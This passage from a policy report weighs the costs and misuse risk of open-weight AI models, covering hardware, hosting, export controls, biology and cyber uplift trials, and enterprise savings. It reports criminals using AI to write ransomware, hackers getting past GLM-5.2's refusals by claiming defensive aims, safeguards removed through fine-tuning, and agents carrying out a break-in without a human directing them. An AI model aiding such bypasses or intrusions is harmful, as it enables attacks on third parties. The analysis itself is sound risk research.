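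At $72 an hour, renting the hardware costs $1,728 a day, or about $52,000 a month. A proficient lone attacker in RAND's second tier, who has $10,000 to spend, could afford nearly six days. Hardware is therefore a serious obstacle for a small group that wants to run the model permanently, but a much smaller one if the group needs it only for a weekend.

Most users would spend less by paying per token than by running their own server. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 (Northflank, 2026). Ignoring input charges, a customer would have to generate 4.8 million tokens an hour, or 1,333 per second, before a $72-an-hour server became cheaper. The two H200 servers in the deployment report generated 147 per second with 54 requests running at once. B300s are faster, but a small group would find it hard to keep even one B300 server busy. Moonshot recommends 64 or more GPUs or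 similar chips, which makes sense for a company serving many customers.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published cost comparisons in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI had models attack simulated corporate networks (cyber ranges), using up to 100 million tokens per run. It also compared the cost of shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

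| Pair | Model | 100-million-token range run | Per shorter task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | about $85 | $15.17 |
| 1 | GLM-5.2 (open) | $46 | $6.12 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | about $85 | $12.50 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The task prices are the better comparison because they show what each model costs to reach the same result, whereas two models can use the same number of tokens and get different distances into a network. For the same task, the open models cost 60% less in one pair and 98% less in the other.

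AISI based these figures on each developer's advertised prices but did not buy access to the open models from their developers, so its real costs may have been different. A developer can also set prices below cost to win customers. The figures do not measure the cost of running the weights independently. At Runpod's rate, $1.19 rents a B300 server for one minute, which is far too short to process 100 million tokens. Providers can charge so little because they share the hardware among many customers and reuse computation when the same text recurs. The cheapest way for a small group to use a large open-weight model is therefore usually through someone else's service.

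### Models that run on one computer

An individual can run either a small model or a heavily compressed large one at home. *GLM-5*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, describes shrinking a 744-billion-parameter model from 1.65 TB to 241 GB at about 2 bits per parameter, and to 176 GB at about 1 bit. A mixture-of-experts model uses few of its parameters at a time, so the software can keep most of them in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper but much slower than GPU memory. Codersera, a how-to blog, lists one 24 GB gaming card and 256 GB of ordinary memory as enough for a 2-bit version of GLM-5.2, which is almost the same size as GLM-5. It repeats a newsletter's estimate that this version keeps about 82% of the original's accuracy. A less accurate model may still be useful for drafting text, but errors accumulate in a task with dozens of dependent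 steps.

Developers also publish smaller models. According to Unsloth, a 3-bit version of GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller sibling of GLM-5.3, runs on a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory, such as some Macs. The full GLM-5.3 cannot run on this class of computer even at 4 bits. *How to Run GLM-5.3 Locally* says it needs a server with a large memory or several GPUs, "not a laptop and not most workstations".

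In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a single high-end gaming card matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that small models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks, so they may lag further behind in practical use. The estimate is more than a year old, and the largest open models have since grown to several trillion parameters, so the best open model is now further from what a home computer can run. For an individual with no budget for servers, the public baseline is effectively the best model that fits on their own machine.

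### Who can alter a model, and who can use the result

Running a model is often enough, but some users want to change it. A hospital might train it on medical notes, and a criminal might remove its safeguards. Full fine-tuning takes far more memory than running a model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, Solaiman and colleagues give 3.25 TB for full fine-tuning and 810 GB for loading the weights at 16 bits. If GLM-5.3 also needs four times its 16-bit size, full fine-tuning would take about 6 TB, or six H200 servers. Lighter methods, such as LoRA, need much less memory because they train only a small set of added parameters.

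*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, sorts users into four tiers by these abilities. The table's last column is based on the memory figures above.

| Tier | Abilities according to the framework | Likely reach in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Leave the weights as they are and use ready-made software and published bypass tools | Small or heavily compressed models at home, large ones through a host |
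| Skilled developers | Have one server and use public tools for light fine-tuning and editing | GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3 on a B300 server |
| Professional teams | Can do full fine-tuning, build agents and optimise whole systems | Retraining GLM-5.3 on several servers |
| Well-resourced actors | Have expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to a developer's | Retraining any open model |

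The framework argues that the risk of misuse at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. It also notes that a professional team or well-resourced actor can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. It isn't obvious why the risk should stay concentrated among well-resourced actors if one capable team can do this work for everyone.

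How much an altered open-weight model helps someone depends on whether retraining or hardware was the obstacle. A model has to be altered only once, and copying the altered version costs almost nothing, but everyone who runs it needs as much memory as the original required. Someone who downloads an altered GLM-5.3 avoids the expense and skilled work of retraining it but still needs a server.

That remaining obstacle is smaller than the framework's argument implies. A single server can run GLM-5.3, which puts it within reach of skilled developers, two tiers below the well-resourced actors. Capable users can also share compressed versions. GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page lists 37 of these and only 3 fine-tuned versions, which is consistent with retraining being hard at this scale, though the list omits versions shared elsewhere. One person can also rent a server and sell access to an altered model.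 If a $72-an-hour server handled 54 users at once, as the two H200 servers did, each would pay $1.33 an hour. However, the seller would need to advertise and take payments, and would be easier for the police to find than 54 people with private copies.

The framework's claim holds for altering a frontier model and for operations that need many copies running at once, but not for occasional use, where a few thousand dollars or a seller is enough. Z.AI has a commercial interest in the claim because it publishes the models, but the framework does not rely on the claim when setting safety limits. The framework recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it, and setting the danger threshold lower than for a closed model. A shared copy does not give a person the scientific or hacking skill they may need to turn a model's answers into harm.

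### Hosted open models

Many companies run open-weight models on their own hardware and sell access by the token, so users need an account but no GPUs or engineering. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models, the most prominent of which are open-weight, accounted for about 61% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. OpenRouter is only part of the market, but the figure suggests that many people use these models without running them themselves.

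A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor and block its users, as the developer of a closed model can. But any company in any country can host the model, so a user banned by one host can go to another, and some hosts may not monitor users at all. A hostile user without hardware therefore gets roughly the access that the least careful host allows.

The framework therefore proposes moving identity checks and monitoring from developers to the platforms that distribute and host models. It acknowledges that this approach is weakened because the original use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. A person who rents bare servers is even harder to oversee, because the rental company has an account and a payment record but does not normally read the model's output.

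Legitimate users can lose part of the benefit of open weights when they rely on an outside host. A hospital that may not send records off-site gains nothing from a cheaper outside service and has to pay for its own server. Independence from a provider also matters in emergencies. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* recounts that after the July break-in, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own systems.

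### What export controls can still reach

Governments cannot recall published weights, but they can restrict the sale of the chips that run them. The American rules began with advanced chips. Since 2022 the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to limit China's access to chipmaking equipment, and more recently it has extended the controls to remote cloud computing, according to the American Action Forum, a US policy institute. These controls have mostly not applied to weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the Biden administration's rule of January 2025 covered certain closed models but excluded models whose developers had published the weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

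A closed model on a company's servers is much easier to control than one whose weights are public. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time. Fable returned on 1 July. No government could have shut off access to GLM-5.2 in the same way, because Z.AI had published its weights in mid-June. The episode made hosted American models a less dependable alternative for foreign firms, and so raised the value of weights they could keep.

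Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a release, but "only at the right chokepoints". Computing hardware is the most obvious one, and how well controls on it work depends on how much an actor needs. Training a frontier model or serving millions of customers takes thousands of chips, while running one copy of GLM-5.3 takes eight.

Smuggling alone could supply that many chips. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* cites reports that smugglers brought tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips into China in 2024. By Spheron's count, one copy of GLM-5.3 at 8 bits needs ten of the older H100 chips, so even 10,000 H100s could run 1,000 copies.

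Legal sales also matter. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip related to the H200, to comply with earlier American limits on sales to China. vLLM lists a 141 GB version of the H20 alongside the H200 as suitable for GLM-5.3 at 8 bits. A control on processing speed does little to stop an actor from loading a model if the permitted chip has enough memory.

Researchers disagree about how much export controls have achieved. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit the computing power of Chinese companies but argues that developers such as DeepSeek have adapted by using memory better and training on synthetic data. AI Frontiers, which supports tighter controls, argues that China remains dependent on US hardware because its developers used it to train 100 of the 103 models they created in one year. The two claims are compatible. Controls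 can slow the training of the next open-weight model and restrict how widely a Chinese company can offer it, without stopping a state agency or a firm with a few servers from running the current one.

The same hardware can also run successive releases. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and serving settings as GLM-5.2, and Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, is the same size and runs on one B300 server. An organisation that has a suitable server can therefore adopt each improvement without obtaining new chips that export controls could block. Controls aimed at China also don't restrict criminals in countries where anyone may rent a GPU.

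## Small groups seeking to cause harm: what biology and cyber studies found

A small group with a few thousand dollars can rent the hardware to run a large open-weight model, and most violent groups have that much. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, according to a study cited in Zhang's survey of developers' safety policies. At $72 an hour, $50,000 pays for 29 days on a server that can run Kimi K3. But the group's members also have to understand the model's answers, notice when they are wrong and carry them out. An undergraduate, a trained biologist and an amateur hacker differ widely in their ability to do this.

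Researchers have measured the effect of skill most carefully in biology, where much of the work is physical. The evidence in cybersecurity comes mostly from real attacks.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial is designed like a drug trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor they worry about, split them at random into two groups and give both groups the same task. One group can use AI models as well as the internet, and the other has only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would produce, the researchers can attribute the difference to the models.

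Developers also use two cheaper methods, testing the model on exam questions and asking specialists to try to get dangerous help from it. Neither method shows what an untrained person would do with the answers. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In a post published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, a researcher who helped run the largest laboratory trial to date writes that nobody knew whether a novice could use a model with such scores to do laboratory work.

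Several things can distort the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio) (2025)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now show AI-written answers, so a control group with ordinary internet access may be getting help from a model. Anthropic has dealt with this by limiting its control group to online resources available in 2023. Participants may also use a chatbot at home, or make little effort if they aren't rewarded for success. A trial with too few people has low statistical power, so it will probably miss a real but modest effect.

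The first trials found little benefit from using a model. In OpenAI's trial of 100 people, access to GPT-4 produced at most a mild gain in written answers about biological threats, too small to distinguish from chance. The RAND Corporation had teams plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a model. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review both in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Both trials used models from 2023, and participants only wrote answers or plans.

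### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a working laboratory. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, recruited 153 people around Boston with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so many knew some biology despite having little laboratory experience.

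Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. The five tasks together modelled reverse genetics, the technique of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a pipetting exercise. The next three were the core tasks of keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. The fifth was measuring RNA. The instructions gave only the goals, so participants had to find out how to do the work and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

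The study randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI models and 76 to a group that had the internet with AI tools blocked. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using models before the split, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

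The preregistered measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference too small to show which group was better. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, and they did so about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but met it among the 128 people who attended almost every session (79.7% against 62.5%).

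Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 26% reduction to more than a doubling, including no effect, though the model gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the whole core sequence, the estimate is 1.32. Applied to the control group's 6.6% success rate, that gives 8.7%, or one or two more people out of 77.

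The models helped people start the laboratory tasks and get further in them. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models got that far. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People with models lost confidence in them between the second and eighth weeks, while people without them grew more certain that models would have helped.

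Specialists had expected a larger effect. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents forecast completion rates for the core tasks of 12% without models and 27% with them. The trial's organisers concluded in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that it gave them "some confidence there was not a large effect". The data support no stronger conclusion, because by Hong and colleagues' own calculation the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

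### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

A second study, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, found a much bigger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of computer-based problems. (This is not the Zhang who surveyed the safety policies.) Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single long design or coding task, either with models or without. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

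Accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high with models as without them, rising from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers report this as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio.

For four of the problem sets, the study also had scores from experts, who could use the internet but no models. Novices with models outscored them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard laboratory troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while the experts scored 22.2%. On a set about molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with models scored 25.3%.

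These comparisons favor the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. An expert with the same models might also do better than either group. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology set, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of the novices with models. The novices were therefore not getting the most out of the models, even on questions that required no lab work.

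The exception to the overall pattern was a virology design task in which every participant received the published paper that described the method. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, not a significant difference. The researchers suspect that the paper supplied most of what the models would have provided. The evidence is imperfect because some models refused to help and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. Still, the result is consistent with the uplift formula, which predicts that a model helps less when someone has a good alternative, such as already having the right document.

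### Why the two results differ

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Physical laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Questions, design and coding, up to 13 hours |
| Models | Mid-2025, safety classifiers off | Mid-2025, with safeguards |
| Main measure | Completing three tasks | Accuracy of answers |
| Without models | 6.6% | about 5% |
| With models | 5.2% | over 17% |

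Physical skill accounts for part of the difference. Judging by eye whether cells are healthy, or handling them without contaminating them, takes tacit knowledge, which people learn mostly by watching and practising. This may be why participants preferred YouTube. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)* describes a smaller trial with novices at Los Alamos. The results also suggested that lack of skill was a bigger obstacle than lack of knowledge, but the trial had too few participants for a statistically significant result.

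Measured uplift also depends on the type of task. In a computer-based study, each additional correct answer raises the average score, but in the laboratory trial, an improvement on one task counted towards the main result only if the same person completed the other two. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA. A novice would struggle to spot such an error, and a single error can block every later step.

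The contrast between the laboratory trial and the computer study looks sharper than it is because the trial had so few successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, at which 153 people would have been enough to detect a difference, but both groups' rates were far lower. The trial does not show that models are useless in a laboratory. Its upper estimate, a 2.62-fold gain per task, is just below 2.63, the bottom of the range in the computer study. Even this comparison is rough, because the first figure is a ratio of success rates and the second is a ratio of odds. Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing estimates from such different studies.

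The models' age explains little of the gap, since both groups of researchers used the leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. But both results are limited as evidence about October 2026, because models and the tools built around them have improved since. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small OpenAI model wrote scripts for a laboratory robot that then assembled DNA correctly. Such a robot removes some of the need for manual skill, but only for people who have access to one. Chan and colleagues also cite researchers who consider the barrier of tacit knowledge overstated, because current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. Those researchers tested the quality of the guidance, whereas the trial tested whether people succeeded. No trial of comparable size has repeated the laboratory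 work with 2026 models.

### Who gains most, novices or experts?

The computer study shows that models can lift novices above unaided experts in written tests, but it does not show that novices gain the most ability to cause harm. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that people of intermediate skill gain most also applies here. Chan and colleagues similarly expect people with some university biology to benefit more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can tell a good answer from a bad one. Specialists in neighbouring fields can use a model to work in an unfamiliar one, while specialists in the field itself mainly save time and cover more ground.

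The direct evidence that uplift depends on expertise is weak. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial included 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. If experts do gain more, that would fit the idea that users need knowledge to benefit, and trials with novices would miss the people whom models help most.

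None of the laboratory trials above tested experienced biologists, partly because novices are easier to compare. Researchers can randomly split 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups and expect the groups to be similar. A recent graduate and a professor with twenty years in virology may both count as experts, so a trial of experts would need many of each to balance its groups.

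A later study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tried to define the novice more exactly. Amazon carried it out with the consultancy Nemesys Insights, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The study set a maximum level of training for each field and a minimum for every field except nuclear. Participants in the biology part needed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology but could not have finished a degree in the life sciences.

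Participants planned attacks in fictional scenarios, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. One group worked without a model, a second had it from the beginning, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This design separates the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. Some plans written with the model received ratings equal to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological weapons. The study tested one developer's model before its release, and nobody carried out the plans.

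Chan and colleagues distinguish the lone actor, who gains information but is still short of skill and equipment, from the organised group, which can divide the work among people with different skills. Small groups also include laboratory insiders, who have access that money cannot easily buy: equipment, materials and permission to use them. A model that only explains and troubleshoots may give an insider the one thing they lack, and the laboratory's usual safeguards won't stop them. A trial with novices provides little evidence about organised groups or insiders.

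### Low-skilled attackers in cybersecurity

Hacking needs no manual skill. Attackers can test code on their own machines, see errors within seconds, and lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. The gains novices made on computer-based biology tasks are therefore probably a better guide to uplift in cybersecurity than the results of the laboratory trial.

Incident reports describe attackers with different levels of skill. In August 2025 Anthropic's threat-intelligence team reported on a criminal who used Claude to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The team concluded that the criminal could not have written or repaired the harder parts, such as the encryption, without Claude. The same report covers another criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.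 The operators of GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese state group, were already skilled and used Claude to work faster.

All three used a closed model, but open-weight models have also appeared in attacks. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025 on malware that sent requests to a Qwen model hosted on Hugging Face and ran the commands it returned. Google's threat-intelligence group later linked the malware to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The commands collected documents and basic information about the computer. A state service could easily have written them in advance, so the case is evidence that attackers use open-weight models, but not that the model gave them much uplift. Bengio and colleagues also note that both criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations.

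In June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. It also reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round the model's refusals, for example by simply claiming that they wanted to protect their own company.

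According to Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, such criminals had previously bought malicious models, prompts that defeat safeguards, and stolen keys to commercial services from other criminals. With GLM-5.2 they could build their own tools for phishing emails and fraud scripts. Because the release replaced things they already paid for, part of the uplift was that they saved money and faced less risk that a supplier would cheat them or a provider would cut them off.

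Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security was more sceptical. He told Axios that many of the AI-generated exploits and malicious programs that researchers had found in real attacks were not very good. He said that criminals overall did not yet have the skill to use AI at the much larger scale they wanted. Others whom Axios quoted stressed how far the skill barrier was falling. Travis Lanham, founder of Armadin, said that GLM-5.2 could help an attacker move through a network and combine weaknesses as an elite human team would.

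Baker described attacks that researchers had already seen, while Lanham described what the model could do. Criminals need time to adopt a new tool, so weak attacks in June don't rule out much stronger ones later. Baker's remark also predates the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents worked together without a human hacker directing them. Those agents ran on closed models and used a lot of computing power, but the break-in suggests that a user's skill will matter less as models carry out more of an operation themselves.

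Money can also make up for some lack of skill. Zhang notes AISI's finding that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when they are allowed to process more text. Open models were also much cheaper in AISI's price comparison, so a small group can afford many more attempts. Repeated attempts help less inside a victim's network, because an attacker who has to learn on the job has little time. According to figures from the security company Mandiant that Zhang cites, intruders in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and about 42% of intrusions lasted no more than a week.

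### How developers describe the actor they fear

Each of these findings applies to a particular kind of person, and the safety policies in Zhang's survey describe very different people. For CBRN weapons, Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", Anthropic's to people with "basic technical backgrounds" such as an undergraduate science degree, and Microsoft's to attackers up to those with doctorates. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's refers to "well-resourced state actors", while Amazon's describes someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking.

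Some of this variety is reasonable, because the main threat comes from different people in different fields. An attack on a power grid may need a state, while a poisoning may need only one person who knows some chemistry. Anthropic also describes different actors for known and new weapons, with better-resourced, expert-backed teams for new ones. But policies on the same field differ too, and terms such as "low-skilled" can hide the differences. For example, two developers may both announce that their models give no meaningful uplift, even though one tested undergraduates and the other tested doctoral researchers.

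Zhang divides each of his six attributes into four or five levels.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into an existing service | Extends what the field thinks possible |
| Prior knowledge of the harmful field | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 people or more |
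| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Zhang compares a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology with a group of five criminals. The researcher acts alone, has little money, can use a university laboratory and has been planning for months. The criminals rent their tools and infrastructure, know how to build software around a model, and want to be paid within days. A policy might call both "moderately capable", but they need different help. The researcher mainly needs help with planning and logistics, so Zhang would test people with doctorates on long planning tasks. The criminals lack knowledge of their target, so he would test whether the model quickly finds and explains information about it.

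Hong and colleagues' participants were beginners with AI and in the laboratory, worked alone, and had eight weeks. In Zhang's terms, their infrastructure was far above the lowest level, because the organisers gave them a laboratory and its materials. Someone working from a flat would have to obtain both, a step the trial did not test, and would probably succeed less often than 5% or 6% of the time with or without a model. Zhang's graduate researcher already has a laboratory and the skills that the novices lacked, so the finding that models barely help novices finish the work does not show that they would be of little help to that researcher.

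If a test found that a model helped a well-funded team of specialists improve a weapon, a developer also could not conclude that it would help an amateur, who might be unable to carry out the first step. A result transfers only to actors who resemble the tested one in whatever limited it. Manual skill and the ability to spot errors limited the novices in the laboratory, but money or access to materials might limit another group.

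The evidence behind Zhang's highest financial level is thin because operations at that level are rare. His levels for time combine records of how long terrorists prepared with data on how long hackers stayed undetected, which measure different parts of an attack. He presents both the financial and time levels as rough guides. The scheme also lets each developer decide which profiles to test, so two developers using it could choose different ones, though readers could see the difference.

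### Applying the trials to an open-weight release

Each trial described here compared access to a model with no access, and the two largest biology studies relied mainly on closed models. None compared an open-weight release with the best alternative the same people had. In the uplift formula, the trials estimate V_a(model) − V_a(internet), while a developer deciding on a release needs V_a(R) − V_a(B_a). OpenAI's test of gpt-oss came closer to the comparison a developer needs, but it measured the models' scores and involved no novices.

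The trials set an upper limit on uplift because an actor's best alternative is at least as good as the internet. The uplift from a release therefore cannot exceed what the same people would gain by using the released model instead of the internet alone. If a trial finds that a model helps novices only a little, an equally capable open release must also add little for similar novices doing similar work. In mid-2025 the limit was low for novices doing physical laboratory work, though the wide interval leaves it uncertain. It was much higher for computer-based tasks.

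How far the actual uplift falls below the ceiling depends on the actor's alternatives. In the computer study, 89.6% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. For those tasks, hosted closed models were already nearly as useful as models without safeguards, so an open release of equal quality would have added little. But the participants were in an approved study and did not risk a ban or a police investigation. A hostile user would face those risks, so closed models would be a worse alternative and an open release would add more.

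The alternatives to an open-weight model change over time. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. If those safeguards work, a hostile novice will get less help from closed models than the participants in the computer study did. An open-weight model of the same quality would then give that person more uplift, even though the model itself had become no more capable.

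Earlier open releases can reduce the counterfactual uplift of a new one. In biology, these include specialised models that predict or design genes and proteins. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 leading tools of this kind, which found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Someone skilled enough to use these tools can already draw on the public ones, and a new general-purpose model adds to them. A novice can do little with the tools directly, so a general-purpose model that operates them on the novice's behalf may add more.

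The ceiling is now out of date. Zhang notes that DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model released in December 2025, scored higher than GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 only became available partway through the laboratory trial, and open models released since V3.2-Speciale are stronger still. The 2025 trials cannot rule out a large gain from a current release, so any estimate of the deaths a release might cause has to extrapolate from them.

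A trial that measured a new release's uplift directly would need three groups: one with the internet, one with the best existing open and hosted models, and one with the new release. The uplift is the difference between the last two. It would probably be smaller than the difference between a model and no model, and so harder to detect. Suppose the success rate was 6.6% in the group with existing models, and the new model raised it 1.32-fold, the gain that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core sequence. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the trial would need about 2,000 people in each group. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks and a dedicated laboratory to test 153 people. Developers release new open-weight models every few months, so they are unlikely to run such a trial for each one and will have to rely on smaller studies of intermediate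 steps or on computer-based tasks.

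## Firms and states without frontier compute

Most firms and states that cannot train a frontier model can still pay to use one, so an open-weight release rarely gives them access to a more capable model. The main benefit is control, since they can decide where their data goes, retrain the model on their own material, run it at a predictable cost and keep it as long as they like. The lower price, which companies usually cite, is the easiest benefit to overstate.

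### Revolut's 90% saving

In April 2026 Revolut, a digital bank based in London, made Z.AI's open-weight GLM the default coding assistant for about 2,000 engineers. David Abitbol, who runs the bank's AI infrastructure, says it now pays a tenth of what it spent on Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CzechCrunch's *Revolut vyměnil Claude za čínské modely*. The model runs on 56 Nvidia B200 GPUs at an average cost of $0.30 per million tokens. Revolut kept the Anthropic and OpenAI tools for the hardest work, although TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'* describes the change as cutting out Claude entirely.

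The 90% figure leaves out cloud services, staff and monitoring, according to an analysis cited by CzechCrunch. It also depends on whether Revolut bought the chips or rents them, which Abitbol did not say. Revolut had earlier given each engineer $300 a month for Claude Code, according to Xataka's *Revolut pasa de Claude Code o Codex*. For 2,000 engineers, that is at most $600,000 a month, a tenth of which is $60,000.

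| | Monthly cost | Saving on $600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 56 B200s bought for $1.7–2.2 million, spread over three years | $47,000–61,000 | about 90% |
| 56 GPUs rented at Runpod's price for the newer B300s | about $363,000 | about 40% |

The purchase price is an estimate that CzechCrunch quotes, and it covers only the chips. Older B200s should cost less to rent than B300s, so the second saving is probably too low. The old bill may also have been higher than $600,000, since some engineers ran up bills of $1,000 to $10,000 a month. Even so, a 90% cut in the system's total cost is plausible only if Revolut got its chips very cheaply.

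Revolut's engineers also use far more tokens now that the bank has removed the limits. Buying them all from Anthropic would have been so expensive that Revolut would never have done it. The saving is therefore best measured against the smaller number of tokens it used to buy, and the extra use counts as a separate gain.

Revolut says that its engineers' coding time fell by 60% and the time from taking on a task to finishing it fell by 70%. Key4biz's *Revolut molla Claude e preferisce modello open weight cinese* points out that the bank did not separate the effect of the new open-weight model from the effect of removing token limits. The gain from Claude Code had been small, which Abitbol attributes to a budget that ran out before the end of the month. Engineers used the unlimited tokens to write code, search internal documents and handle support tickets. Unlimited use of Claude might have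 had the same effect, but Revolut was not willing to pay for it.

Getting this far took months of engineering. At first the system needed more than ten seconds to begin answering, and Abitbol says anyone who simply loads the weights onto GPUs will get poor performance. His team cut the wait to under two seconds on the same number of chips, partly by storing the weights at 4 bits instead of 8. Key4biz doubts that smaller companies could easily do the same.

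Revolut began with GLM-5.1 and later replaced it with GLM-5.3, according to Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un'AI cinese installata in casa*. If Z.AI had never published GLM-5.3, the bank would still have had GLM-5.1 and most of the saving, so the uplift from GLM-5.3 is only its improvement over GLM-5.1.

### Savings at other firms

Other large companies report smaller cuts, or cuts with several causes. The table draws on Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, and on The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models*.

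| Firm | Reported result | Other causes and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | 34% less per request, 52% less per session | Also reused stored prompts and lowered the models' effort settings |
| Pinterest | Under 8% of the cost of comparable closed models | Applies to its open models, which it trains further on its own data |
| AT&T | Up to 56% less on some tasks, with quality down 2% | Followed the introduction of software that picks a model for each request |
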